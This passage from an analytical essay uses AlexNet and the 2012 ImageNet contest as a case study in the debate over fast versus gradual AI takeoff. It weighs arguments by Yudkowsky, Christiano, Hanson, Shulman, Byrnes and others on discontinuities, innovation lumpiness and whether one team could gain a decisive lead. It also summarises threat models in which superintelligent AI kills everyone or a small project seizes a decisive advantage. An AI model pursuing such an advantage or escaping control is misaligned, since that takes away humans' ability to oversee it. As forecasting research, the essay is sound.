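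Some of the established groups switched to neural networks. The Oxford team came third in 2012 with hand-designed image features and a support vector machine, then second in 2014 with an error of 7.3%, using networks of up to 19 layers. The University of Amsterdam's team switched gradually. In 2013 it won the contest in object detection, a new task that required programs to find every object in a picture. Its system relied mostly on hand-designed features and used a convolutional network only to adjust the scores.

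A public ranking encourages researchers to switch methods at the same time. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, argues that a large dataset is not enough to drive progress, and that the contest mattered because every group trained on the same images and faced the same hidden test. When laboratories test their methods on their own pictures, researchers can attribute a rival's success to easier pictures or luck. The shared test made that hard to do after October 2012. The size of the margin also mattered, because a group whose support vector machine was improving by a point a year could hope to close a one-point gap with another year of tuning, but not a ten-point gap.

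Late entry also makes adoption more abrupt. In the invented example from earlier, suppose 100 groups use the established method, and each will switch once the challenger's lead is large enough to justify the effort. The leads they require are spread evenly from two points to eight. If the challenger enters every year, it leads by five points in year 2 and nine in year 3, so half the groups switch after the second contest and the other half after the third. If it first appears in year 3, all 100 switch at once, because they are just as willing to switch as before but first learn of the lead when it is already nine points.

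Switching also took little money or time. AlexNet ran on two gaming cards, and its paper described the design in enough detail for others to copy. By 2014 several teams, including Oxford's, were building on Caffe, a shared software package for training convolutional networks, so they did not have to write their own GPU code. Vision researchers already knew how to handle images, run experiments and fit models to data. They could learn the new method in months and had a year until the next contest. An airline or a steel company that finds a better technology has to wait until its old equipment wears out or accept the loss of scrapping it. A vision laboratory had to give up only its expertise in hand-designed features, which was painful for the people who had it but did not slow down newcomers.

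The speed of adoption is therefore a poor guide to how capability was changing. Krizhevsky's talk in Florence raised the audience's opinion of neural networks, though the networks themselves did not improve during it. Much the same method had worked on digits and traffic signs a year or two earlier, but most vision researchers had kept using their existing methods.

According to Sevilla and colleagues, speech recognition researchers came to accept deep learning between 2009 and early 2012, before AlexNet, and four leading speech laboratories published a joint statement of that view in 2012. Speech and vision researchers had access to the same chips and papers, but they switched at different times because each community waited for a convincing result on a problem it cared about.

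Large gains don't always make a field switch methods, either. The gains of 2014 and 2015 were proportionally larger than the gain of 2012, but they didn't cause a switch because almost everyone was already using deep networks. Someone who judged progress by such switches would notice 2012 but miss the two later years.

Adoption does affect later progress in capability. The 2012 contest had six teams, one of them working on deep networks. Two years later it had 36, nearly all working on deep networks and reading each other's results. Some of the faster progress after 2012 must have come from having so many teams on the same approach, though it is hard to say how much, since chips were improving and budgets were growing in the same years. A sudden change in what researchers believe can therefore speed up a technology that had until then been improving steadily.

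## How do proponents of a fast takeoff read 2012?

Karpathy argues for gradual progress on the grounds that most of AlexNet's ingredients were old or had been improving for years. Yudkowsky could accept these facts and still expect a sudden takeoff, because in his view gradual improvement in the ingredients is not evidence against sudden results. In his 2021 commentary on *Takeoff speeds*, he argued that a new system can share nearly all its parts with earlier ones and yet do far more than they did. He added that anyone who looks hard enough will find something continuous in any history, however abruptly the results arrived.

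Yudkowsky was writing about advanced AI and did not discuss AlexNet there. His argument fits it well at some points and badly at others.

### From parts to abilities

Christiano expected the strongest AI to be preceded by one that changed the world almost as much. Yudkowsky objected that technology doesn't usually translate smoothly into ability, or ability into effects on the world. For example, an AI with 19 of the 20 key insights behind a later system need not have 95% of its intelligence. Similarly, the prototypes the Wright brothers built before their Flyer were not aeroplanes that flew 80% slower.

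Yudkowsky's main example from AI was AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaGo broke the trend in Go with very little new technique. Yudkowsky listed ReLU units among the parts it took from earlier work, and these had been one of AlexNet's more notable features four years before.

Christiano attributed AlphaGo's jump to increased spending. Individual programmers had set the earlier records in computer Go before DeepMind assigned a large team to the problem. He thought the jump was worth only a few years of progress. Carl Shulman, a researcher who shared this reading, anticipated the break in the trend. In *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress*, a 2021 discussion, he says the reading was a big part of why he bet on AlphaGo to beat Lee.

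The same reply does not work for AlexNet. Krizhevsky and Sutskever were graduate students who used two gaming graphics cards that any rival laboratory could have bought. The computing power behind the best entry rose suddenly without a sudden rise in spending. In this respect, AlexNet supports Yudkowsky's case better than the example he chose.

AlexNet supports the fast-takeoff view less well on the question of how a nearly complete system performs. When Krizhevsky and colleagues removed parts of the network, it kept most of its lead over the older methods, so having most of the parts was enough to get most of the advantage.

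Yudkowsky claimed only that a nearly complete system *can* fall far short, and a network without backpropagation would have learned nothing. But backpropagation had been well known in the field since 1986, so no realistic forerunner of AlexNet in 2011 lacked only that. One might have lacked dropout, but nobody reported what AlexNet's error would have been without it.

### From abilities to effects

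Yudkowsky's argument that a small difference in technology can make a large difference in impact fits 2012 better. His favourite example is the chimpanzee, which he thinks has at least 95% of the human brain's technology but less than 10% of the human impact on the environment. He also asked for an example of a cryptocurrency that came out a year before Bitcoin, had all but one of its ideas and carried a tenth as many transactions, implying that there wasn't one.

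*Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?* repeats the point about brains. It is part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The page describes human brains as three or four times larger than chimpanzee brains and otherwise a slightly upgraded version of the same hardware. It does not mention 2012, but the description would suit AlexNet, which changed how a whole field worked even though it differed from LeCun's 1998 cheque-reading network mainly in having a thousand times as many weights.

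The Swiss networks of 2010 and 2011 are an even closer match. They had most of AlexNet's components and classified traffic signs more accurately than people did, yet most vision researchers carried on as before. Yudkowsky had this sort of forerunner in mind when he wrote that a slightly worse AI often does exist, but does not produce the exciting result that persuades a company's board to spend $100 million on scaling up. The traffic-sign networks of 2011 were the slightly worse AI, and AlexNet produced the exciting result a year later.

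Christiano responded to the chimpanzee argument that evolution did not select apes for usefulness, and that things nobody is trying to improve often change abruptly. Engineers will be trying to make AI useful, he argued, so its usefulness should rise more steadily. Yudkowsky did not see why this answered the observation that our ancestors had improved so quickly.

AlexNet is some evidence against Christiano's answer, because top-5 error fell abruptly even though every team in the contest was trying to reduce it. But only four teams competed in 2011 and six in 2012, which is much less effort than he had in mind. And Christiano was talking about economic and military power, whereas in its first year or two AlexNet mostly affected what computer scientists chose to work on.

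### Precursors after the fact

The argument's main weakness is that any evidence can easily be made to fit it. Yudkowsky guaranteed that after any fast takeoff, people would be able to find, in hindsight, earlier systems that seemed to foreshadow it. If someone points to the traffic-sign networks as forerunners of AlexNet, a defender of his view can answer that they were not the relevant kind. If nobody could find a forerunner, the defender could count that as even stronger support.

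An observation favours one theory over another only if that theory made it more likely. Suppose historians would find smooth-looking forerunners of AlexNet 95% of the time if AI abilities had grown gradually, and 90% of the time if they had jumped. Finding them would favour the gradual theory by only 95 to 90. So Yudkowsky is right that a list of old ingredients, like Karpathy's, proves little. But proponents of a fast takeoff can't count 2012 as a success for their theory either, unless they can say beforehand which forerunners would have been evidence against it.

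Christiano pressed Yudkowsky on this, arguing that anyone who wants credit when events surprise their opponents has to say something in advance about what to expect. Yudkowsky's view allowed strange jumps before the end of the world but did not require any.

Shulman suggested that "huge kinks in loss graphs" for programming or for problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition, would count in Yudkowsky's favour. (Loss is the measure of error that training reduces.) The kinks would have to come from one group's discovery, without more computing power, and be much bigger than the gain from the transformer, the 2017 network design behind today's language models. Yudkowsky agreed that such kinks were much more likely on his view than on Christiano's, though he did not predict any within three years.

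AlexNet passes part of this test. A single group raised the yearly cut in the winning error from 9% to 36%. But it did so largely by scaling up an old design, and Shulman was asking for a jump that more computing could not explain. He also said that progress in software is not so uneven that ten years of gains arrive in one. AI Impacts' estimate that AlexNet represented three to six years of progress is consistent with that.

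Yudkowsky pointed out that proponents of a slow takeoff can also adjust their story afterwards. Home computers became much faster between 1990 and 2000 but not between 2010 and 2020, yet people kept Moore's law looking steady by changing what they plotted. The ImageNet results can also look more or less steady depending on the measure, since AlexNet's lead over the trend doubles if one plots images per mistake instead of raw error.

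In practice, Yudkowsky also accepts that evidence can count against his view. He counted GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, as support for Christiano, because Christiano's view had predicted more specifically than his own that a larger model would work so well. This is a fair way to compare the two views, but it requires forecasts made before the event. Without such a forecast for image recognition, either side can only explain the 2012 result after the fact.

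### Where this side names AlexNet

Christiano asked supporters of a fast takeoff for their best historical examples of a key insight setting off sudden progress. Yudkowsky answered with humans and chimpanzees, fission weapons, AlphaGo, the Wright brothers, AlphaFold 2 and the transformer. He did not include AlexNet, although half of his examples come from deep learning. He was typing comments as he read, so the omission may not be significant, but the list is not evidence that 2012 is one of his standard examples.

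AlexNet does appear in *But aren't there big obstacles to reaching superintelligence?*, another page of the supplement to the 2025 book. According to the page, AI struggled for decades to tell a picture of a cat from a picture of a car, and the turning point came in 2012. The page then covers the victories at Go and GPT-3. It argues that AI may still need more "architectural insights" like the ones behind AlexNet, in which case researchers will probably find them, or that it may cross some threshold without any more.

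This is an argument that the field overcomes its obstacles. Someone who expected a slow takeoff could agree with all of it, because it includes no claim that progress is sudden when an obstacle is overcome.

Its description of AlexNet as an architectural insight is also open to question. The architecture was mostly LeCun's, and the main change since the 1990s was scale. Yudkowsky and Hanson had argued in 2008 over whether AI advances through architecture or through accumulated content. Calling AlexNet an architectural insight supports Yudkowsky's position, although much of the evidence supports Hanson's.

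The supplement points out that AI could hardly hold a coherent conversation in 2019, and that success was not twenty years away. But success with large photographs was about twenty years away when LeCun built his first networks. The supplement partly answers this by noting that far more people now work on such problems. Private investment in AI was over twenty times higher in 2025 than in 2012, and there were six times as many research teams. This growth should shorten the wait, but it should also make it harder for three people to find something that everyone else has missed, which weakens the case for another AlexNet.

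*Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?* says that Yudkowsky and Soares's conclusion does not depend on the speed of takeoff. They argue that superintelligent AI would kill everyone whether it arrived quickly or slowly. They bring up thresholds as a reason to act early, because there may be little time left once the danger is clear.

### New systems on steeper curves

Soon after Christiano published *Takeoff speeds* in 2018, Soares explained that he thinks "discontinuity" is the wrong word for what he expects. In his view, people build AI systems in different ways, and each system improves along some curve as its makers construct it and as it learns. Some curves are very steep early on, as the one for Google's search engine must have been when it went from not working to working a little. AlphaGo's successor, AlphaZero, made no great leap during its training, but DeepMind had rebuilt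 the old design so that it learned much faster. For Soares, the real disagreement is over whether most of the improvement in early human-level AI will come from existing systems moving up their curves or from new systems starting on steeper ones.

He did not apply this to 2012, but the ImageNet results are fairly clear. If the older methods had kept improving at their 2010 to 2011 pace, the winning error would have fallen by about 30% between 2011 and 2015, to roughly 18%. It actually fell by 86%, to 3.57%. Nearly all the improvement came from a new kind of system that improved faster than the older methods.

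AlexNet's training shows what Soares meant by steepness. The network began with about the error rate of random guessing, which is 99.5% with five guesses among 1,000 categories. Five or six days later its error was below 20%, so at some point that week it surpassed the best results of the older methods.

Katja Grace of AI Impacts replied to Soares that this kind of steep improvement during training matters only if the finished system is far better than the one before it. She uses "discontinuity" to mean a gap between successive systems. A program that learns everything in a week but ends up only slightly ahead of last year's winner has changed very little. By her measure, AlexNet is interesting because it was a few years ahead of the trend, and its week of training is irrelevant.

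It is also hard to say what counts as a new system. The winning entry had eight layers in 2012 and up to 152 in 2015. If each year's winner was a new system, new systems account for nearly all progress in AI, including the steady progress Christiano expects. If the winners were all versions of one system, the only change of curve was in 2012, and about three quarters of the proportional improvement up to 2015 came afterwards, while many groups worked publicly along the new curve. Soares's distinction works well for the switch away from support vector machines but is little help in understanding the following three years.

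Even a steeper curve can be slow by the standards of a fast takeoff. Soares imagined a system that might surpass all human knowledge in an afternoon, shortly after its makers first got it working. On ImageNet, which tested one narrow task, programs took three years to get from the level of an untrained volunteer to that of a person who had studied the categories.

### A small group with a different method

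At the end of his exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky noted that new technologies often begin as odd prototypes within large fields, because the best investment was not where everyone was looking. The money spent on the Wright Flyer was tiny compared with the world's spending on travel. Neural networks were in a similar position in computer vision before 2012. Christiano thought the Flyer had to become much better before it mattered, which was also why so few people had worked on it. One could say the same of AlexNet as a product, but hardly as research.

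Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, has built a forecast around such a prototype. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) argues that large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, will never become superintelligent. He expects superintelligence to come from another method that resembles the learning algorithm of the human cortex. He cites the brain as evidence that a fairly simple method exists. A small genome is enough to specify the brain, and humans used the same brain design that evolved on the savannah to invent farming, science and rockets.

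He guesses that one gaming graphics card, or something like it, could train an AI to human level. Getting from a seemingly irrelevant system to a superintelligent one might take between zero and 30 person-years of research, spread over two years at most. He contrasts this with the millions of person-years required in *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario in which language models lead to superintelligence. In his forecast, takeoff would be sudden and local even if the AI did nothing to improve itself.

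Byrnes's scenario of a small team with a gaming card and a method that most experts ignore sounds very much like Toronto in 2012, but he does not make the comparison. He mentions 2012 once, saying that deep learning was still "a backwater" then, to argue that if so much can happen in 13 years, nobody should be sure that superintelligence is decades away. His examples of valuable inventions that could have come much earlier are wheeled suitcases, a new shape of baseball bat, Bitcoin and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions. He concedes that such cases are rare.

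He needs these examples to answer the obvious objection that somebody would have found a far better method if one existed. He also points to causal inference, the study of how to tell causes from correlations, where confusion lasted for decades until the computer scientist Judea Pearl and others supplied a simple framework. His expectation that language models would remain a convenience for researchers, like a code editor, looks doubtful now that AI does a growing share of the research at leading laboratories.

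*New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten, considers how different a new method would have to be from current ones. It arranges the discoveries behind today's chatbots as a family tree, with neural networks at the root, modern deep learning higher up and the transformer above that. It argues that human-level AI will very likely use neural networks, since the brain is one, and probably deep learning too. If so, the next method may have more in common with today's AI than AlexNet had with the support vector machines it replaced, and more of what researchers already know would carry over.

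The most detailed reply to Byrnes came from Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, in a comment on the essay. Greenblatt argued that before anyone has the complete method, somebody will have a weaker version that needs far more computing power, and will probably combine it with language models. He expects someone with a large cluster of machines to have a system that automates big parts of AI research more than a year before a gaming card can train a superintelligence. He also argued that a method with a simple core can still take a long time to develop. A 30-page guide could explain the core of a language model, but getting to today's models took many years.

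The history of AlexNet mostly supports Greenblatt. Weaker versions came first and won smaller contests, and about twenty years passed before LeCun's simple design had its great success. The hardware is evidence against him, because the breakthrough used two gaming graphics cards rather than a large cluster.

The work that followed also looks unlike what Byrnes expects. The contest had 24 teams in 2013 and 36 in 2014. If each put in only one person-year, they had put in 60 by the time of the 2014 contest, when the winner's error was 6.7% and a trained person's was 5.1%. A single well-informed team could have done it with less, since much of that effort was duplicated. Still, it took this much work to get from an untrained person's level to almost a trained person's at naming photographs, and Byrnes allows at most half as much for the last stretch to superintelligence.

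Byrnes has grounds for rejecting the comparison. He argues that language models get most of their power by imitating what people have written, so they become useful early and then have trouble going further. A brain-like AI, in his view, would have to work everything out for itself, and its development would be nearly complete by the time it did anything impressive. AlexNet learned from labels that people supplied, which makes it more like the language models.

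Byrnes also argues that progress can be gradual only if something slow holds it back, and he can't see what that would be for a brain-like AI. Deep learning after 2012 had obvious constraints. Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote that they were waiting for faster chips and bigger datasets. Byrnes expects his method to need little computing power or data. If he is right, the pace of progress after AlexNet is a poor guide to how quickly brain-like AI would advance. But his estimate that one gaming card would be enough is a guess based on theories of the brain, and nobody has yet built the system that would test it.

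## How do proponents of continuous progress read 2012?

Shulman, who expects fairly continuous progress, said in a 2021 discussion that AI milestones are disproportionately likely to fall at "an unusually friendly part/jump of a tech tree" (a map of which inventions make others possible). His example was AlexNet and the move of neural networks to GPUs. He still expected most milestones to fall elsewhere, and he doubted that the cause would be an algorithmic change of a kind computer science had never seen.

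Proponents who take this view accept that AI sometimes jumps and that it did so in 2012, but they can still expect most milestones to be reached through ordinary progress. Suppose a technology advances 100 units in total, through 80 steps of one unit and two jumps of ten. The jumps make up only about 2% of the advances but cover 20% of the distance, so a milestone placed at random has a 20% chance of falling within one. On average, a jump passes many more milestones than a small step does, but the small steps together pass most of the milestones as long as they cover most of the distance.

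ImageNet roughly fits this. The winning error rate fell by 24.6 percentage points between 2010 and 2015, and AlexNet's year accounted for 38% of that fall, or 22% on the logarithmic scale. AlexNet passed the untrained volunteers' score and a 2015 program passed the trained person's, but two human milestones are too few to test the idea.

Shulman had another reason to doubt that a giant jump would come just before takeoff. In *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress*, he said that broadly human-level AI would set off an intelligence explosion in less than a year, with AI rapidly building better AI. He thought weaker systems would have produced a great deal of economic value by then. This feedback explains the extreme speeds he expected, so his account doesn't also need a secret algorithm. Finding one at that moment, with no cruder predecessors, would be a "separate, additional miracle". For instance,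 if such algorithms appeared once in fifty years, the chance of one in any given year would be about 2%.

That reasoning assumes that the two events are independent. Byrnes thinks a new algorithm will start the intelligence explosion, in which case the timing is no coincidence. Shulman can only respond that such algorithms are rare.

### Crowds and money

Christiano's argument depends on how many people are working on a problem. In November 2021, Yudkowsky told him about EfficientZero, a program that learned Atari video games from about two hours of play, and suggested that it refuted his view. The writer Gwern then estimated that the closest earlier program would have needed about four times as much play to match it. Yudkowsky agreed that a gain of this size was weaker evidence against Christiano's view.

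Christiano was not very surprised, because few people had been working on that measure. He defended this view with two generalisations. The first is that when many people are making slow, steady progress on a problem, giant jumps are rare and account for a minority of all progress. The second is that when a lot of money is at stake, many people usually work on the problem. Together, these imply that progress should become smoother as AI becomes more valuable, and Christiano said he expected machine learning to get less jumpy as the field grew.

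He also ranked several areas of AI by how competitive they were. From least to most competitive, they were EfficientZero's area, language modelling (training programs to predict text) in 2016, computer vision in 2014, language modelling in 2021 and computer vision in 2021. He expected anything close to world-transforming AI to be far more competitive than any of these. He estimated that even language modelling in 2021 was a thousand to ten thousand times smaller than the semiconductor industry.

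Christiano did not place 2012 on the list, but computer vision must have been less competitive then than in 2014, since the ImageNet contest grew from six teams in 2012 to 36 in 2014. Few groups were training large neural networks, and little money depended on an ImageNet score. Christiano's generalisations are therefore consistent with a large jump in 2012. They imply that a similar jump is much less likely today, when companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI and would pay a great deal for a method that beat everyone else's.

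But they do not fully explain AlexNet. Christiano said that the likelihood of a jump depends on how fast progress has been, how many people have been trying to improve the same measure, and how much effort the new project puts in. Only four teams competed in 2011, which makes a jump in 2012 less surprising. But the contest's slow progress and the new project's team of just three people make it more surprising.

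Shulman explained the effect of crowds by the law of large numbers, which he thought was a good first approximation when thousands or millions of people contribute to a technology. When a field's yearly progress is the sum of many independent contributions, good and bad luck tend to cancel. If each team's contribution typically varies by as much as its own average, the total from six teams varies by about 41% from year to year, compared with 17% for 36 teams and 1% for 10,000 teams.

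Error fell about four times as much in 2012, the year of AlexNet, as in 2011. Random variation among six similar teams would hardly ever produce such a large difference, so the small number of teams is not enough to explain it. One contribution must have been much larger than the rest. How much smoother progress would have been with many more teams depends on how unequal contributions usually are.

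### How uneven is innovation?

Hanson calls this inequality "lumpiness". Progress is lumpy if it arrives in a few big packages and smooth if it arrives in many small ones. He cares about it because a team that finds a very big lump might get far ahead of everyone else. He thinks people often overestimate such concentration. In *How lumpy AI services?*, Hanson (2019) recalls that Marx and Engels expected a monopolist to take over each industry and the monopolists to merge into a few giant firms.

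Hanson's evidence comes mostly from outside AI. In AI Impacts' 2019 interview, *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he described a record of the best locomotives since about 1800, in which the biggest jumps make up a small fraction of the total improvement. As in 2008, he argued that big insights need many small ones, which spreads their effect over time. He also measures the importance of research results by how often other papers cite them. The most-cited papers receive a fairly small share of all citations, and the distribution has nearly the same shape in every field.

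The argument about crowds depends heavily on how the sizes of advances are distributed. Suppose a field goes from producing 100 advances to 10,000. If advances at least twice as big are four times as rare, the biggest advance's share of total progress shrinks about tenfold. If they are only slightly more than twice as rare, it shrinks by about a third. (When the chance of an advance bigger than *x* falls as 1/*x*^a, with *a* above 1, the share of the biggest of *n* advances shrinks roughly as *n*^(1/a − 1). The two cases are *a* = 2 and *a* = 1.1.) In the second case, a hundred times as much research would do little to prevent another AlexNet.

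Hanson's citation data suggest the milder kind of inequality, but citations may not measure the size of advances. In a 2018 blog post, he noted that they might instead depend on a paper's rank within its field. The best paper of the year would then collect a similar share of citations whether it improved on its rivals by 1% or by 40%, and every field would look equally lumpy. Hanson thought this unlikely and suggested checking patents, whose value is easier to estimate. But he told AI Impacts that fields may differ in lumpiness "in some more fundamental sense" that citations don't show. If they do, the finding that all fields have the same citation distribution is weak evidence about AI.

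Hanson wrote the 2018 post after Yudkowsky cited AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go without human games, as evidence against him. Hanson replied that one large earthquake should not much change anyone's estimate of how often earthquakes of each size occur. Two large advances in a row would be stronger evidence. By the same reasoning, AlexNet alone is limited evidence, though ImageNet error also fell by a large proportion in each of the next three years. Several teams produced those later reductions, which fits Hanson's picture of a whole sector speeding up better than it fits one project pulling ahead.

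When later asked whether the fall in ImageNet errors was evidence of lumpiness, Hanson answered that it deviates much less from the trend when scaled against the hardware and other resources used. This is probably true of AlexNet, since graphics cards gave it far more computing power than ordinary processors would have. But the jump is then in computing power, and an observer would still have had to predict that somebody would suddenly apply that much more of it to the ImageNet contest.

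Hanson added that some part of any large area is always progressing faster than the rest, so the question is whether the fast-moving part is unusually large. ImageNet classification was a small part of AI in 2012, and AI was a small part of the economy. By that standard AlexNet was a local irregularity, but this conclusion depends on how large an area one considers.

### Where does a crowded field end?

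The main objection to Christiano's defence concerns the same choice, because after any surprise a defender of continuous progress can define the field so narrowly that the winner has no competitors. Computer vision in 2012 had its own conferences, a contest that had been running since 2005, and many established groups working on object recognition, but hardly anybody used large neural networks. If the field is computer vision, a giant jump happened in a crowded field and Christiano's generalisation failed. If it is large neural networks for images, the field was nearly empty and the generalisation never applied.

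In a thread about the EfficientZero exchange, a commenter objected to Christiano that his supporters could say their theory had survived even if a small group used some "Technology X" to build AI that transforms the world. They could say that AI was a crowded field but Technology X was not. The commenter compared this to the Wright brothers' success, which came when few people were building heavier-than-air flying machines but plenty were working on balloons and airships.

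Christiano answered that the same argument applies to fusion reactors, solar panels, rockets and semiconductors. If neglected areas often produced abrupt breakthroughs, the history of those technologies should contain many of them. He accepted that a technology few people are working on sometimes quickly overtakes the best existing way to do something people care about, but he thought this accounted for a minority of progress.

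His wording suggests drawing the boundary around tasks that people care about, even ones as broad as making money, rather than around the methods they use. This boundary is harder to move afterwards, because one can identify a task before knowing which method will win. But it removes half of his defence of 2012. The task was recognising objects in pictures, so the people working on it with support vector machines count as part of the crowd, and he can no longer excuse the jump by saying that neural networks were unfashionable. His remaining defence is that image recognition was worth little money at the time, so the crowd was small by the standards of a major industry.

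Another participant in the thread pointed out that progress should be more jerky in narrow areas than in broad ones, where many gains and setbacks average out. A project that could rival the rest of the world would have to stand out on a scale of trillions of dollars. The commenter was not fully convinced by this argument, because a few inventions matter so much more than others that averaging may not smooth out the large jumps. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, had an enormous effect but might look modest in an average over all military technologies.

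A future method could still come from a neglected area of research. Christiano agreed that new methods can appear suddenly, but he thought the scale at which this happens keeps shrinking relative to the field. People ignore a new method in a small area until it beats the old one, but in a big area they usually notice it and invest heavily in it well before then. He thought the remaining surprises came mainly from large private projects that kept quiet for a while, perhaps for 20 person-years of work, and that even these were becoming rarer.

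He gave deep learning as an example of a technology that attracted investment before it overtook the alternatives. By alternatives he meant human workers and ordinary software, and compared with those he still called deep learning useless for nearly all tasks in early 2022. Most vision researchers did ignore neural networks until they won at ImageNet, but on his account that 2012 win was an early crossover in a small area. He placed the crossover that matters to the economy later, long after investors had begun putting large sums into deep learning.

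The commenter replied that laboratory and market progress follow different curves, and that AI might become dangerous while it is still a laboratory system. With ImageNet, laboratory progress came first and was abrupt. Another participant answered that any AI intelligent enough to be dangerous could also earn billions of dollars. This would be reassuring if developers brought the AI to market at each stage, but it does less to rule out a system that becomes valuable and dangerous within the same few months.

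The commenter also doubted that crowds make progress smooth. Smooth progress may instead attract crowds, because people of ordinary skill can contribute to a field that offers many small, profitable improvements. If so, a large workforce is evidence that today's methods can still be improved in many small ways, but it is weak evidence about whether a very different method remains to be found. ImageNet's history is compatible with this, since the number of teams grew sixfold after AlexNet had shown that there was something to improve.

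### A change like the start of deep learning

The commenter modeled one thought experiment on the events of 2012 and after. In it, Technology X changes the course of AI as much as the start of deep learning did, but does not immediately transform the world. Companies invest heavily in it, and it leads to world-transforming AI much sooner than the earlier trend implied. The commenter thought that Christiano considered this scenario very unlikely, and that his supporters could explain it away if it happened.

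Christiano said this might not represent his view fairly. He thought AI was reasonably likely to look quite different within 20 years, but fairly unlikely to change that much within five. Nearly five years later, the leading models still descend from the transformer, so his five-year forecast has held up so far.

The two then found that they agreed more than they had expected. The commenter suggested that a new idea usually starts at about the level of the best existing method and improves faster from there, so progress speeds up without a jump. Christiano thought this was broadly compatible with his view, except that he expected the new idea to start out worse. Neither ruled out a lasting change in the rate of progress. The halving time for ImageNet error fell from nearly eight years to less than a year and a half, and a change that large would make forecasts from the old trend badly wrong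 even without a jump.

How much warning people would have is less clear. A participant who defended continuity said that observers should be able to extrapolate the trend of Technology X and see at least three years ahead that it would win. In 2009, three years before AlexNet, Hinton's group already had promising results in speech recognition. But nobody could have extrapolated neural networks' error on ImageNet, because there were no earlier results. People could have seen the warning only if they were willing to generalise from one task to another, and few vision researchers were.

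### Do ships and bridges say anything about AI?

Christiano's appeal to fusion and solar panels assumes that other technologies are evidence about AI. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, could not see how. He argued that the sizes of ships and bridges have no obvious connection to whether there is an undiscovered algorithm that reasons like a scientist on modest hardware, and that investors in even a perfectly efficient market can be surprised by facts nobody has discovered.

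He asked people to imagine being told in 1800 that entirely new physics would one day make possible a bomb that could destroy a city. To estimate whether the bomb might also destroy the Earth, he argued, they should think about physics, however uncertainly, rather than the history of boats. He also thought that AI already had a more relevant precedent, since human intelligence had taken over the world once. He compared worrying about how few technologies take over the world, given that precedent, to standing in a bookshop and worrying that most shops don't sell books.

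Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, defended using base rates as a starting point. If one technology in twenty has had a sudden large impact, he would start at about 5% for the next one and adjust as he learned more about it. He compared this to estimating the chance that a woman named Alice keeps a fake skeleton hidden in her home. Someone who knows nothing about Alice should start at less than 10%, based on other people's homes, then raise the estimate a little if she loves Halloween and a lot if she runs a haunted house every year.

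By the end, the two mostly disagreed about whether advanced AI would involve anything like "totally new physics". Shah agreed that new physics would be a good reason to move away from 5%, but he saw nothing like that in AI and did not see why the human brain should be a different kind of thing from a convolutional network. Bensinger thought the relevant evidence would have to come from computer science and the study of human thinking.

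AlexNet only partly supports Shah's view. It was a convolutional network, an old design, built on a much larger scale, so it changed its whole field without a fundamental discovery. But it still produced a jump in performance. Even if human-level AI comes from scaling up today's methods, some measures of its abilities may still jump.

Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster who took part in the same discussions, said that comparing AI with bridges did not require the two to be alike. People try hard to improve both, she said, so one can ask how often such efforts produce an idea that makes things much better all at once. Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, added that history may show that large leaps of insight are rare, or that people habitually exaggerate the difference between old and new technologies. Bensinger replied that neither point would have helped anyone in 1800 estimate the power of an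 atomic bomb.

The base rate also depends on what counts as a jump. In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, AI Impacts calls the rate of large discontinuities "extremely low" and sees no convincing reason to expect a higher one for AI. But AI Impacts also estimates that AlexNet was only three to six years ahead of trend, so it would not count as a large discontinuity. A low base rate for large discontinuities therefore does not show that events like 2012 are rare.

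### Would a new method continue at the old pace?

One participant in the thread about Technology X doubted that new ideas usually change the trend. Jim Keller, a chip designer, has described Moore's law as a series of separate S-shaped curves. Each technique for shrinking transistors works for a while and then reaches its limit, and engineers replace it with another, so the overall trend looks steady.

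*New Paradigms Won't Save You*, by Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, applies a similar idea to AI. He expects the next method to start where language models stop and improve at the same rate. Laboratories have little reason to risk money on alternatives while bigger language models keep getting better. If those improvements stop, he expects a few months of confusion while laboratories try existing proposals, until one works and progress resumes.

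To estimate when a new method might arrive, Alexander uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something that has lasted a certain time will probably last about as long again. He dates the transformer to nine years ago and modern deep learning to sixteen, so his median estimates for the next advances of those sizes are nine and sixteen years from now. He gives them a one-in-four chance of coming within about three and five years, respectively. These figures match a formula in which the chance of waiting more than *t* more years, after *a* years have passed, is *a* / (*a* + *t*). Dating deep learning from AlexNet in 2012 instead of 2010 barely changes the result. The rule is very rough, since it derives a whole probability distribution from a single interval. Alexander thinks it may overstate the wait, because the number of AI researchers is growing fast.

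He therefore doesn't see continuous progress as a reason to worry less about AI. In his view, even someone who thinks human-level AI requires a breakthrough as big as deep learning should take seriously the possibility that it arrives around 2030.

On ImageNet, the new method started almost ten points ahead of where the old one had stopped, with AlexNet, and then improved at a different rate. Alexander could reply that no group in 2012 resembled today's large laboratories, which watch for alternatives and could adopt one as soon as the old method stalled. That is plausible, but it means his forecast relies on AI research having changed since 2012.

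Alexander also argues that a change of method would cause little delay, because the new method would not have to wait for computing power. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, and in his view developers spent most of that time scaling up. A method discovered in 2030 could quickly get enough computing power to train networks the size of a human brain. But this could also make the change more abrupt. If a new method suited the data centres of 2030 much better than language models do, it could leap ahead on its first large training run, as AlexNet did on graphics cards.

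## Did the team that made the breakthrough keep its lead?

For Hanson, the real disagreement was about locality, the idea that one team could gain power over everyone else. That would take more than a method that leaps ahead on its first large run. The team would also have to stay ahead until it had a decisive advantage, meaning that nobody else could catch up with it or resist it. AlexNet is a useful test because the ImageNet contest results record both the team's lead and other teams' attempts to close it.

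One small team made the discovery. ImageNet's 2012 results list three people on the Toronto team and seven on the runner-up team, from the University of Tokyo.

### What the team made public

The score sheet also included a paragraph in which the Toronto team described most of its method: the number and type of layers, the 60 million weights, the use of dropout and of units that train quickly, and the training time of about a week on two GPUs. A competent rival could have started work from that description in October 2012. The full paper followed in December, and Krizhevsky also released cuda-convnet, the GPU code he had written for the project.

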